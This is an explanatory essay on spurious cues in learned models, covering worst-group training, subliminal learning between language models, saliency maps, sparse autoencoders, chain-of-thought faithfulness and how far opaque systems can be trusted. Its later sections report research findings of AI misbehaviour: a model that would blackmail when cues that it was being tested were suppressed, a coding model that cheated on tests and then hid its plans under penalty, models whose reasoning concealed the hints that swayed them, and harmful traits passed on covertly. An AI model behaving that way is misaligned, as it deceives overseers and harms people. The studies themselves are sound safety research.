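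The list can't show how common these errors are overall, because it includes only fields where someone looked for errors and found them. AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests that 650 papers is a vast underestimate, since systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the studies they sample. That seems likely, though an affected paper's conclusion can still be right.

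Four papers on predicting civil wars had reported that complex learned models did better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. One had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and another had used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models had no substantial advantage in any of the four papers. They say nobody could have found these errors just by reading the papers.

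### Giving rare combinations more weight

A team that can't collect new data but has a few examples that go against the cue can give those examples more weight in training. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) studies this with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and placed on new backgrounds, usually water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

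The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is the network's accuracy on the group where it makes the highest proportion of errors. A network trained in the standard way was right on 97.3% of test pictures on average, but on only 60.0% in its worst group.

Standard training reduces the average error over all the pictures. Suppose the error is 1 on each of the 56 rare pictures and 0.01 on each of the others. The average is then only about 0.02, so training has little to gain from the rare pictures. Sagawa and colleagues instead reduced

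the largest, over all groups, of the average error within the group

which in this example is 1.

By itself, this raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9% on Waterbirds but left it at 41.1% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The networks were large enough to memorise the exceptions, so even the worst group had almost no training error left to reduce.

The researchers therefore made memorising harder by adding a strong penalty for large weights or by stopping training early. The table shows the results on Waterbirds.

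| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Standard, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Standard, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Worst-group | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Worst-group, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Worst-group, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The penalty and early stopping made the standard network much worse on its worst group. It could no longer memorise the exceptions, and getting them wrong did little harm to its average performance. Combined with worst-group training, the same two measures gave the best results. The average accuracies are all within about four points of one another, so a builder who looked only at the average could easily have picked a network that fails on most of the rare birds.

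In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that two simpler methods worked about as well as the best methods of the time and made training faster. One discarded examples until the groups were the same size, and the other gave examples from small groups more weight. On Waterbirds, discarding examples until every group had 56 pictures would leave 224 of the 4,795.

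*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) helps explain why discarding 95% of the data could help. It gives a proof for a simple kind of classifier whose boundary depends on the most extreme examples. When extreme values are fairly common, a large group contains more of them than a small one, so it has too much influence on the boundary. Making the groups equal in size removes this advantage. Large neural networks may behave differently, so the proof is only a partial explanation.

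Idrissi and colleagues also found that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than for training them. A team may therefore need to label the backgrounds of only a small set of pictures and use that set to choose a model.

### When nobody knows the cue

Somebody still has to identify the cue before labelling it. In the tank story, the researchers would have had to record the weather in each photograph, and if they had thought to do that, they would have noticed the problem anyway. Weighting also requires some examples that break the pattern. If every tank was photographed under cloud, more photographs from the same source won't supply any.

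Labelling the right cue may not be enough either. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare group of the Waterbirds dataset. Most of the methods it compared lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy, even though every picture still had labels for bird and background. The paper's own method held up better, but it also needs people to define the groups.

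A careful person might notice a misleading cue in photographs by looking, but experiments with language models suggest that some influences can't be found this way. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a language model, the "teacher", that it loved owls, then had it produce sequences of numbers. They filtered out any mention of the trait and trained a "student", which started as a copy of the same model, on what was left. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that such students then chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning*, and also used numbers to pass on broadly harmful behaviour, even after removing numbers with negative associations.

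Gisler and colleagues replaced the numbers with ordinary sentences, which the teacher had to paraphrase faithfully. When the teacher was instructed to love dolphins, its paraphrases of sentences unrelated to animals raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19 points, compared with paraphrases by a teacher without that instruction. The rise was still 18 points when the sentences said that dolphins were vicious bullies. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tested, and the change for owls could have been due to chance.

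One likely explanation is that an instruction to love owls slightly changes the model's internal calculations, which happens to change the numbers it writes. When a copy of the model learns to write the same numbers, its calculations shift in a similar direction, and it also acquires the preference for owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reproduced the effect in two other models, Gemma and Llama. Adding random noise to the parameters shared by teacher and student made the effect 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, which suggests that the link between animals and numbers is largely an accident of the particular model. Such a link would also explain why the effect is weak or absent when teacher and student start from different models.

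*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the student mostly learns one fixed addition to its internal numbers, similar to the change the instruction causes in the teacher. Hadley and Gultepe, however, didn't find this in students whose teachers had been given an instruction.

### How far the effect goes

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student model, trained on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the question came with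 the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them. The original model's rate was 8.9%. A tester who left out those instructions could easily have missed the preference.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that the claim about LoRA was wrong. Nief and colleagues had used the same step size for every add-on, but small add-ons need larger steps. With the step size adjusted for each, the smallest add-ons picked up the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its parameters trained. With 500,000 sequences, full training also transferred the preference strongly.

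In this case, adding new sequences from the same source made the hidden influence stronger, while repeating a small set many times had much less effect. Feng and colleagues also conclude that checking only the data isn't enough, since the same data can have little effect under one training method and a large effect under another.

Most of these experiments use harmless preferences, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports more complicated cases. One student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated requests. Others, trained only on numbers, tried to cheat in 58.3% of the games they played. The students never matched their teachers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that preferences learned from numbers can also affect images, and that the effect remained in most students when the add-on was much larger.

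Even if people can't see the influence, a program might find the examples responsible for it. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tried three methods that estimate how much each training example contributed to a preference. In one model, removing the highest-ranked examples worked well against a preference for dogs but less well against one for elephants. In another model, ranking whole examples was hardly better than chance except for dogs. The most reliable approach overall was to look for places where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. But this requires training those other teachers, so the auditor has to know roughly what kind of preference to look for.

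Changing the training may help, though the evidence conflicts. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reduced the effect with a penalty that keeps the student close to the original model, especially early in training. Feng and colleagues found that several other penalties made it stronger. The mitigation study also found that training on numbers from a teacher with no special preference can change a student's preferences, so a fair test has to compare that teacher's students with students of a teacher that has the preference.

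This risk arises mainly when a model is trained on the output of a closely related model, so it doesn't apply to photographs of tanks. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced the data and testing that model directly. For photographs, builders can similarly record the day, place, camera and roll of film for each picture, which they also need to know for a grouped split.

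## Whether looking inside a model reveals the cue

Most tests for a wrong cue work better if somebody already suspects that cue. People who worry about opacity often assume that reading the learned rule would reveal the cue without anyone having to guess it first, and this did happen once in a hospital.

### The rule about asthma

The neuroscientist Aaron Bornstein describes in Nautilus how a team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that the others could be treated as outpatients. The team tried neural networks and programs that learn readable rules, and the neural networks were right more often. But one of the readable rules was to send home pneumonia patients who also had asthma, although asthma makes complications much more likely.

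The rule matched the records. The hospital sent patients with both pneumonia and asthma to intensive care, and this worked so well that they almost never developed severe complications. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of ordinary pneumonia patients develop complications, and that patients who also have asthma develop them 25% of the time on an ordinary ward but 5% of the time in intensive care. The records then show 5% for patients with asthma and 10% for everyone else, so a program that learns from them will treat asthma as halving the risk. If the hospital followed the program's advice and stopped sending patients with asthma to intensive care, their complication rate would rise from 5% to 25% or more.

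This rule would have improved a model's score on a held-out test, because the held-out patients with asthma had been in intensive care too. It would also have improved the score on an external test at any other hospital with the same policy. Rich Caruana and his colleagues, who reported the case in 2015, wrote that "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". They had to infer this because nobody could read the networks, but they were probably right, since the networks had learned from the same records and fitted them better.

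Reading the rule exposed a fault that the usual tests would have missed. The fault was easier to spot because every doctor knows asthma is dangerous. If the hospital had given the same extra care to patients with an unusual blood result that doctors had no firm opinion about, they might have mistaken the resulting rule for a discovery.

Caruana and his colleagues recommended models that add up a separate contribution from each fact about the patient:

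risk score = a + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

Each contribution can be drawn as a curve or a bar. A doctor who sees that asthma lowers the score can have that term changed without altering the rest of the model.

### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, builds rule-based systems for decisions such as prison sentencing and medical diagnosis. She distrusts after-the-fact explanations of models people can't read. She told Nautilus that there could be many such explanations for a model, and that people may just pick the one they want to be correct. In a 2019 article, she argued that if an explanation always matched the model, it would itself be a readable model, and nobody would need the original. If it doesn't always match, it is wrong about some cases, and the reader doesn't know which.

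This is a strong argument when a decision depends on a short list of facts about a person. Readable models are sometimes less accurate, as they were in Pittsburgh. Dmitry Malioutov, a researcher at IBM, offered an insurance company a neural network and a less accurate model made of rules. The company chose the rules, although every percentage point of accuracy mattered to its business. Zachary Lipton, another computer scientist, argued for the opposite choice. He wrote that one purpose of machine learning is to use more features than any person could consciously consider, so researchers with enormous datasets could rely on empirical success instead. The asthma rule is a good counterexample to his argument, because it fit the hospital's records.

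Photographs are harder, since nobody can write down a short rule in terms of pixels. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) compromised by keeping the early layers of an image network and replacing only the last one, which normally combines 2,048 features to score each class. Their replacement used only 20 to 30 features per class. In one comparison, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.0% to 72.2%.

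They then showed people five of the features used for an unnamed class and asked which of three pictures the model would score highest. People were right 63% of the time with the new layer and 36% with the ordinary one, where guessing would give 33%. The new layer made the model easier to predict, but people who had seen some of its features were still wrong more than a third of the time.

The method also revealed an overcorrection. A program for detecting toxic comments had treated the names of religions and nationalities as signs of toxicity, so its developers trained a new version to ignore them. With only a few features to inspect, Wong and colleagues saw that the new version used such words as evidence *against* toxicity. Adding "christianity" to the end of one rude comment lowered its score from 0.52, just above the threshold for calling it toxic, to 0.49, just below it.

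### Greying out parts of a picture

An *explanation method* is a procedure for finding out what a trained model's output depended on. The best known is probably LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They designed it to work on any classifier without looking at the parameters.

To explain why a program classified a picture as a wolf, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels. It makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and runs the program on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the program's output from which patches are visible, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. It shows the user the few patches with the largest weights.

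Suppose there are only two patches, the animal and the snow, and the program gives these probabilities of a wolf.

| Animal visible | Snow visible | Probability of "wolf" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.95 |
| No | Yes | 0.90 |
| Yes | No | 0.15 |
| No | No | 0.10 |

The sum 0.10 + 0.05 × animal + 0.80 × snow fits all four rows exactly. LIME would therefore highlight the snow.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with a deliberately bad classifier of wolves and huskies. They trained it on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. They then showed ten pictures with the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had called a wolf without snow a husky and a husky on snow a wolf. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations.

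| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the program | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped a good deal, but the test was easy. Nearly half the students had thought of snow before seeing the explanations, because the two mistakes pointed to it. Also, no group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so some of the change could have come from having longer to think.

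The same paper has a less artificial example, a program that learned to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity in an old collection of online discussions. It was right on 94.0% of held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the program's accuracy was only 57.3%, not much better than guessing.

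Another version, trained after somebody removed many of these words, scored lower on held-out messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone who went by the held-out score would have chosen the worse version. Most people who saw explanations from both chose the better one, although they had no training in machine learning. In a further experiment, people marked suspicious words for removal over three rounds, which took about eleven minutes in total, and accuracy on the web pages rose.

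A reader can easily see that "Posting" has nothing to do with God, but the patches in a picture may be harder to judge, and some cues don't belong to any patch. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a program labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", LIME can't reveal its reliance on the tone by hiding patches. The same problem arises in the tank story, where LIME could highlight a cloudy sky, but if a network relied on overall brightness, LIME would spread the weight thinly across the whole picture.

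### The horses with a tag

Other explanation methods follow the calculation inside the model. They usually produce a saliency map, or heatmap, in which brighter points matter more. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the score for a class and works backwards, dividing the score at each step among the inputs in proportion to what each contributed.

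Suppose a model gives a picture a score of 10 for "horse", with 8 coming from unit A and 2 from unit B. Three quarters of A's input comes from the lower left corner and the rest from the animal, so the corner gets 6 of A's 8 and the animal gets 2. All of B's input comes from the animal, which gets another 2. The heatmap then shows 6 for the corner and 4 for the animal, which add up to the original 10.

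In the older classifier that recognised horses by a copyright mark, the heatmaps highlighted the corner of the image containing the mark. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the PASCAL collection had a source tag there. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the contest's organisers nor its participants noticed the tags for many years.

The researchers also checked the heatmap by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while a neural network's score hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

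The researchers named such models after Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. A commission of experts apparently accepted the performance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because the horse was responding to the questioner's posture. Pfungst learned this without looking inside the horse, by changing one thing and repeating the test, much as the researchers did with the Ferrari.

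People also have to inspect heatmaps one by one, and even experts looking for such cues can miss them. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes in the collection and found nothing odd about how the neural network recognised aeroplanes. They then had a program group similar heatmaps. In one group of aeroplane pictures, the bright points lay along the edges, where the developers had added padding, usually plain blue, to make the pictures square. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, so the network was using this cue too.

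### Heatmaps that hardly change

A heatmap method that picks out whatever is prominent in a picture would highlight the animal regardless of what the network had learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, one layer after another. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so a heatmap that depends on what the network learned should change completely.

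The simplest kind of heatmap, which shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed this test. So did GradCAM, which does something similar for the last layer that retains information about position. But the heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that gives sharper pictures, stayed almost the same. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines in a picture and has no learned parameters.

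Other methods gave mixed results. Some multiply each pixel's effect by its brightness. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels have zero brightness, so the product is zero whatever the network has learned, and the shape of the digit always shows. The values behind these heatmaps did change, from positive to negative, but a person looking at the heatmaps could easily have taken them for explanations of a working network.

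The researchers also trained networks on random labels, which left no real rule to learn. Some of these networks' heatmaps still highlighted the digit. A developer who judges a model by whether its heatmaps look sensible might therefore approve one that has only memorised its examples.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the results depend on the task. If a picture contains only one object, any reasonable heatmap will highlight it, whether or not the network is trained. The paper used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the answer. The heatmaps then highlighted the right object and differed clearly from those of a random network. Guided Backpropagation did as well on this version of the test as the simplest method. This is a fair defence of the methods, but many real photographs have one obvious object in the middle, and a sensible-looking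 heatmap of such a picture is still weak evidence about the rule.

### Cues that nobody suspects

The horse tags were visible, and the people looking at the heatmaps knew what a horse looks like. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the user does not know which cue to look for.

Researchers deliberately trained faulty models on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each case they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as a cue to the training pictures of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other pictures changed the answer to that class more than 85% of the time. In a sound model, this happened less than 10% of the time.

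When the researchers knew about the tag and chose pictures that contained it, the heatmaps of faulty models usually highlighted it, but those of sound models often did too. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where a perfect match scores 1. For dog breeds, the simplest heatmaps scored 0.71 for the faulty model and 0.76 for the sound one, which ignored the tag. None of the heatmap methods could reliably reveal the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

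A user who doesn't suspect a tag may well pick pictures without it, because it was only in the training pictures of one class. A heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model for identifying dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only some of them about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median answers.

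| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answers | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group given both a warning and concept scores clearly rejected the faulty model. Concept scores measure how much an output depends on a concept that the user names in advance, such as stripes. Heatmaps lowered the median rating for the faulty model from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who are unsure about a model may well use it anyway.

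*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a way to compare all kinds of explanation by how well they reveal an unknown cue, and according to its subtitle, some may be effective. But people may not notice a measurable difference between two models' explanations, and a developer normally has no sound model to compare with.

People have found unsuspected cues with heatmaps. A heatmap showed Dietterich that his insect classifier was using bubbles, and the heatmaps for the COVID-19 detectors highlighted the letters in the corner of the X-rays. These cases are strong reasons to use heatmaps, but they don't show how often heatmaps work, since people who looked at one and missed the cue had nothing to publish.

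### Features inside a network

Heatmaps show where in the input a cue might be. Another approach is to study what the parts of a network respond to. Jason Yosinski, a computer scientist, found one unit in an image network that seemed to respond to faces. To check, he had a program adjust random static, pixel by pixel, until the unit responded as strongly as possible. When the program was restricted to images that resemble real photographs, it produced ghostly but recognisable caricatures for many units. Without that restriction, it usually produced more static. So a unit that responds to faces may respond just as strongly to images that look like nothing to a person.

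Single units in language models are even less readable, because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second program that learns to rewrite the list of numbers inside a layer as a sum of a few patterns:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Here x is the list of numbers, each v is a fixed pattern called a *feature*, and each f measures how active that feature is. There are 64 times as many features as numbers in the list, but nearly all of them are inactive at any one time, which makes each feature more likely to represent something a person can name. The researchers then estimated how much the model's output would change if they set each f to zero. The features with a large effect, and the links between them, make up a *circuit*.

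They used this to remove a perfect spurious cue. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. Giving more weight to female professors and male nurses couldn't help, because the data had none. The classifier's circuit had 67 features. The researchers read the passages that activated each one, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and switched those off. They tested the edited classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

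| Classifier | Right about profession | Match with gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Switched off, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The output of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about half the time. Removing the features brought the match rate most of the way to that level, without using any examples that went against the cue. When the researchers tried the same method with ordinary units instead of features, they could interpret hardly any of them and gave up.

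This is the best evidence that looking inside a model can fix what data alone can't. Its main weakness is that the people who judged the features had set up the experiment and knew that gender was the cue. Marks and colleagues say the method doesn't require this knowledge, but the study with 200 people suggests that knowing the cue can make a big difference. Gender is also easy to put into words, while people might not be able to interpret a feature for the texture of one hospital's X-rays.

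The model was also tiny by current standards, with 70 million parameters, and the features left between 1% and 15% of the variation in its internal numbers unexplained. When the researchers studied how the same model makes verbs agree with their subjects, they found features that detect whether a subject is singular or plural and others that detect the start of a phrase or clause describing the subject. This comes close to the grammar Nielsen had hoped people would find in such models. But the circuit small enough to label by hand reproduced only about a fifth of the model's performance on the task.

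In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic looked inside a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages, including ones for smallness and for opposites, and other features then produced the answer in the right language. This suggests that the model has something like a shared store of meanings, which the old phrase tables didn't have. However, the researchers said their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

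### Words that a model is about to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method from Anthropic that looks more narrowly for concepts a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. The method measures how changing the numbers at each layer affects the words the model produces later, and averages the effect over many different texts to get a pattern for each word. If the pattern for "spider" is active, the method lists "spider", even if the word never appears in the output.

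The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes experiments that tested whether these patterns affect the model's answers. The researchers asked a question that depended on how many legs a spider has. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. These experiments are better evidence than a heatmap because the researchers changed the internal state and got the answer they predicted.

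They also found a cue behind a good test result. In one safety test, a model reads invented company emails and has a chance to blackmail a supervisor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally doesn't do it. But while it was still reading the emails, its internal representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model attempted blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on signs that the situation was a test, which nobody could have learned from the test score. Those signs might be missing in real use.

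The method could miss spurious cues. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *No Space Like J-Space*, the model can do sufficiently automatic tasks without any such words becoming active. When the researchers suppressed all the patterns, the model still wrote fluently, classified sentences and answered simple factual questions, but it could no longer reason in several steps or compose rhymes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the two kinds of processing to a person's deliberate plans and the unnoticed adjustments that keep the body upright. A rule such as "snow means wolf" takes only one step, so it is probably automatic, in which case this method would not find it.

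### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model relied on the wrong cue, a reader might hope to find it mentioned in that reasoning.

Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue almost certainly caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the cue.

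In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude would mention hints that swayed their answers. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and others began with solved examples in which the right answer was always A. Such hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations the researchers read that supported a hinted answer, only one mentioned the hint. The others gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

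Models trained specifically to reason in writing mention hints more often than other models, but still not reliably. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with several kinds of hint, including an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

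The same researchers also trained a model on tasks where hints pointed to wrong answers and rewarded it for giving those answers, which made the hint a perfect spurious cue. The model learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. A developer who read the reasoning would almost certainly have missed the model's reliance on the hint.

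Written reasoning is more useful when a model needs it to do the task. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a second model caught a coding model cheating on its tests much more often when it read the reasoning as well as the code. The coding model often wrote down its plan to cheat. When the researchers penalised it for writing such plans, it learned to leave them out and went on cheating. The hints may have appeared so rarely in written reasoning because following a hint takes just one step, while cheating at programming usually takes several.

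Asking a model afterwards how it got an answer is no better. In Anthropic's 2025 research, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum in one set of features and working out the last digit in another. When asked how it did this, it described the standard school method of carrying the one. Its training text contains many descriptions of that method and none of its own calculations.

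The results from 2026 give a further reason for caution. The Decoder describes an example in which Claude counted silently from one to five. The words active inside it included "counting" and "consciousness", neither of which appeared in the output. Gurnee and colleagues say their method uncovers internal reasoning and reactions that don't appear in the model's output.

Another approach uses a program to describe a model's internal numbers in ordinary sentences, then checks the description by rebuilding the numbers from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a successful rebuild is like Clever Hans's correct answers. It confirms that the description contains the right information, but not how the model used that information to get its answer. Finding that out would require changing the internal state that the description refers to and seeing whether the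 answer changes.

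## The argument from opacity to unexpected failure

Looking inside a model sometimes reveals a wrong rule, but not reliably. Critics conclude that people who use opaque systems should expect failures they can't foresee. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument briefly in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), part of an email debate with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. He warned that if people don't understand how an AI classifies its training examples, and it then enters a drastically different context, it may classify new cases in ways those people never would.

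For learned systems in general, the argument has five steps:

1. Nobody can state the rule that a large learned system follows.
2. People's confidence in the system therefore rests on tests.
3. A test covers only the conditions under which somebody collected the examples.
4. In use, the system will sooner or later meet other conditions.
5. Some of its failures will therefore be ones that nobody foresaw.

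The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because a system fails under new conditions only if its learned rule differs from the intended one under those conditions. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky makes the more careful claim that a change of context leaves "no statistical guarantee from past success to future success", which allows that the system may still work perfectly well.

So the argument also needs the claim that learned rules often differ from intended ones in ways that tests miss. The X-ray and radar cases show that this happens, but not how often. They give fairly strong support to the conclusion for learned systems as a group, but much weaker support for any particular system.

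### What people know without the rule

People may know a good deal about a network from its design, training data and behaviour even if they can't state its whole rule. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen suggests asking a tank detector to mark which pixels belong to the tank. A network that had learned only overall brightness would do no better than guessing. He also expects that this network's first layer would look like random noise to a specialist, instead of the usual lines and curves.

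Each check of this kind excludes some of the rules the network might be following. If the network marks the tanks correctly, it isn't relying on brightness alone, but it may still recognise only one model of tank, or only tanks seen from the side. Partial knowledge is enough when it excludes every rule that would fail in the planned use, but nobody can list all those rules.

In 1996, Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip that could tell a low tone from a high one without any timing parts. As Branwen describes it, the finished circuit worked only with the help of parts of the chip that weren't connected to the rest, which may have acted through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit was fully reliable only within the range of about 10 °C that the room had covered during the two weeks of evolution, and it worked less well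 on another part of the chip. More tests in the same room during those two weeks would not have revealed the temperature problem.

The argument therefore requires only that nobody can state enough of the rule to say where it will stop working. This is true of most large networks, and may also be true of some systems that people wrote by hand. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a post by a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, points out that a program with 200 logical rules may be easy to follow, and asks what happens to this advantage when there are 100,000.

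### Trust without insight

Some philosophers see nothing wrong with trusting a process that nobody can follow. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend this view for computer simulations, which have far more steps than a person could check. They build on Alvin Goldman's *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs.

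Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, but a good cup that an unreliable machine makes by luck is no reason to expect another. The person drinking the coffee doesn't need to know how the machine works. Similarly, a scientist can be justified in believing the result of a reliable simulation without being able to follow the calculation.

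Goldman's version requires only that the process be reliable. Durán and Formanek think this is too lax for science, so they also expect researchers to give reasons to believe their methods for checking a simulation are reliable. Some of the methods they discuss apply to learned systems better than others.

| Reason for trust | In a simulation | In a learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The program solves its equations correctly | No equations describe the intended rule |
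| Validation | The results match measurements | The outputs match the labels in held-out and external tests |
| Robustness | Very different models give the same result | Different networks agree, but they may share a cue |
| Track record | Earlier simulations succeeded | Earlier outputs were right, under earlier conditions |
| Expert knowledge | Experts find the assumptions sensible | Experts can judge the outputs but rarely the rule |

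Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represents individual people, and the other represents populations linked by travel. If such different models agree, the result is less likely to come from a quirk in either. Agreement among fifty copies of an image network trained on the same photographs is much weaker evidence, because the copies could all have learned the same cue.

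*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a system's reliability gives people "defeasible reasons" to use its outputs, meaning reasons that new information can overturn. An example of such information would be the news that a hospital has bought a different scanner.

*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) discusses such changes using the idea that knowledge must be *safe*, which means roughly that a person who knows something couldn't easily have been wrong about it when judging in the same way. The girl who tells salt from sugar by the blue jar is right every time at home, so her method looks reliable. But if her mother could easily have filled the jars the other way round, the girl was right partly by luck.

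If a doctor and a program disagree, reliabilism suggests following whichever is more reliable. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects that people already use such programs for serious decisions without knowing which is more reliable.

Durán and Formanek are right that people can be justified in trusting something they don't understand, but a process is reliable only under certain conditions. An espresso machine built for Italian voltage may make excellent coffee every day in Milan and poor coffee in Chicago. The buyer can at least read the voltage on a label, whereas a learned system comes with no complete list of the conditions it needs.

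### Drugs that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before they understood how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure how lithium stabilizes mood after half a century of prescribing it.

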